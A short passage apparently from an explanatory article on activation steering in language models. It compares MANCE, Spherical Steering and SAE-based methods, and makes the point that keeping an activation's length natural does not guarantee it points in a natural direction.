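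MANCE does not need to model the overall shape of the natural activations, but it can use only the variation present among neighbouring activations. Avitan and colleagues expect its advantage to shrink if natural activations fill most of the available dimensions, because the constraint would then exclude very little.

Respecting one aspect of the geometry doesn't guarantee a better edit. Yang and colleagues tested Spherical Steering, which rotates activations towards a target direction without changing their length. On the smaller Gemma model, Spherical Steering and the two SAE methods each improved the overall score on English prompts by less than 0.1. An activation can have an ordinary length and still point in a direction that no natural activation takes.
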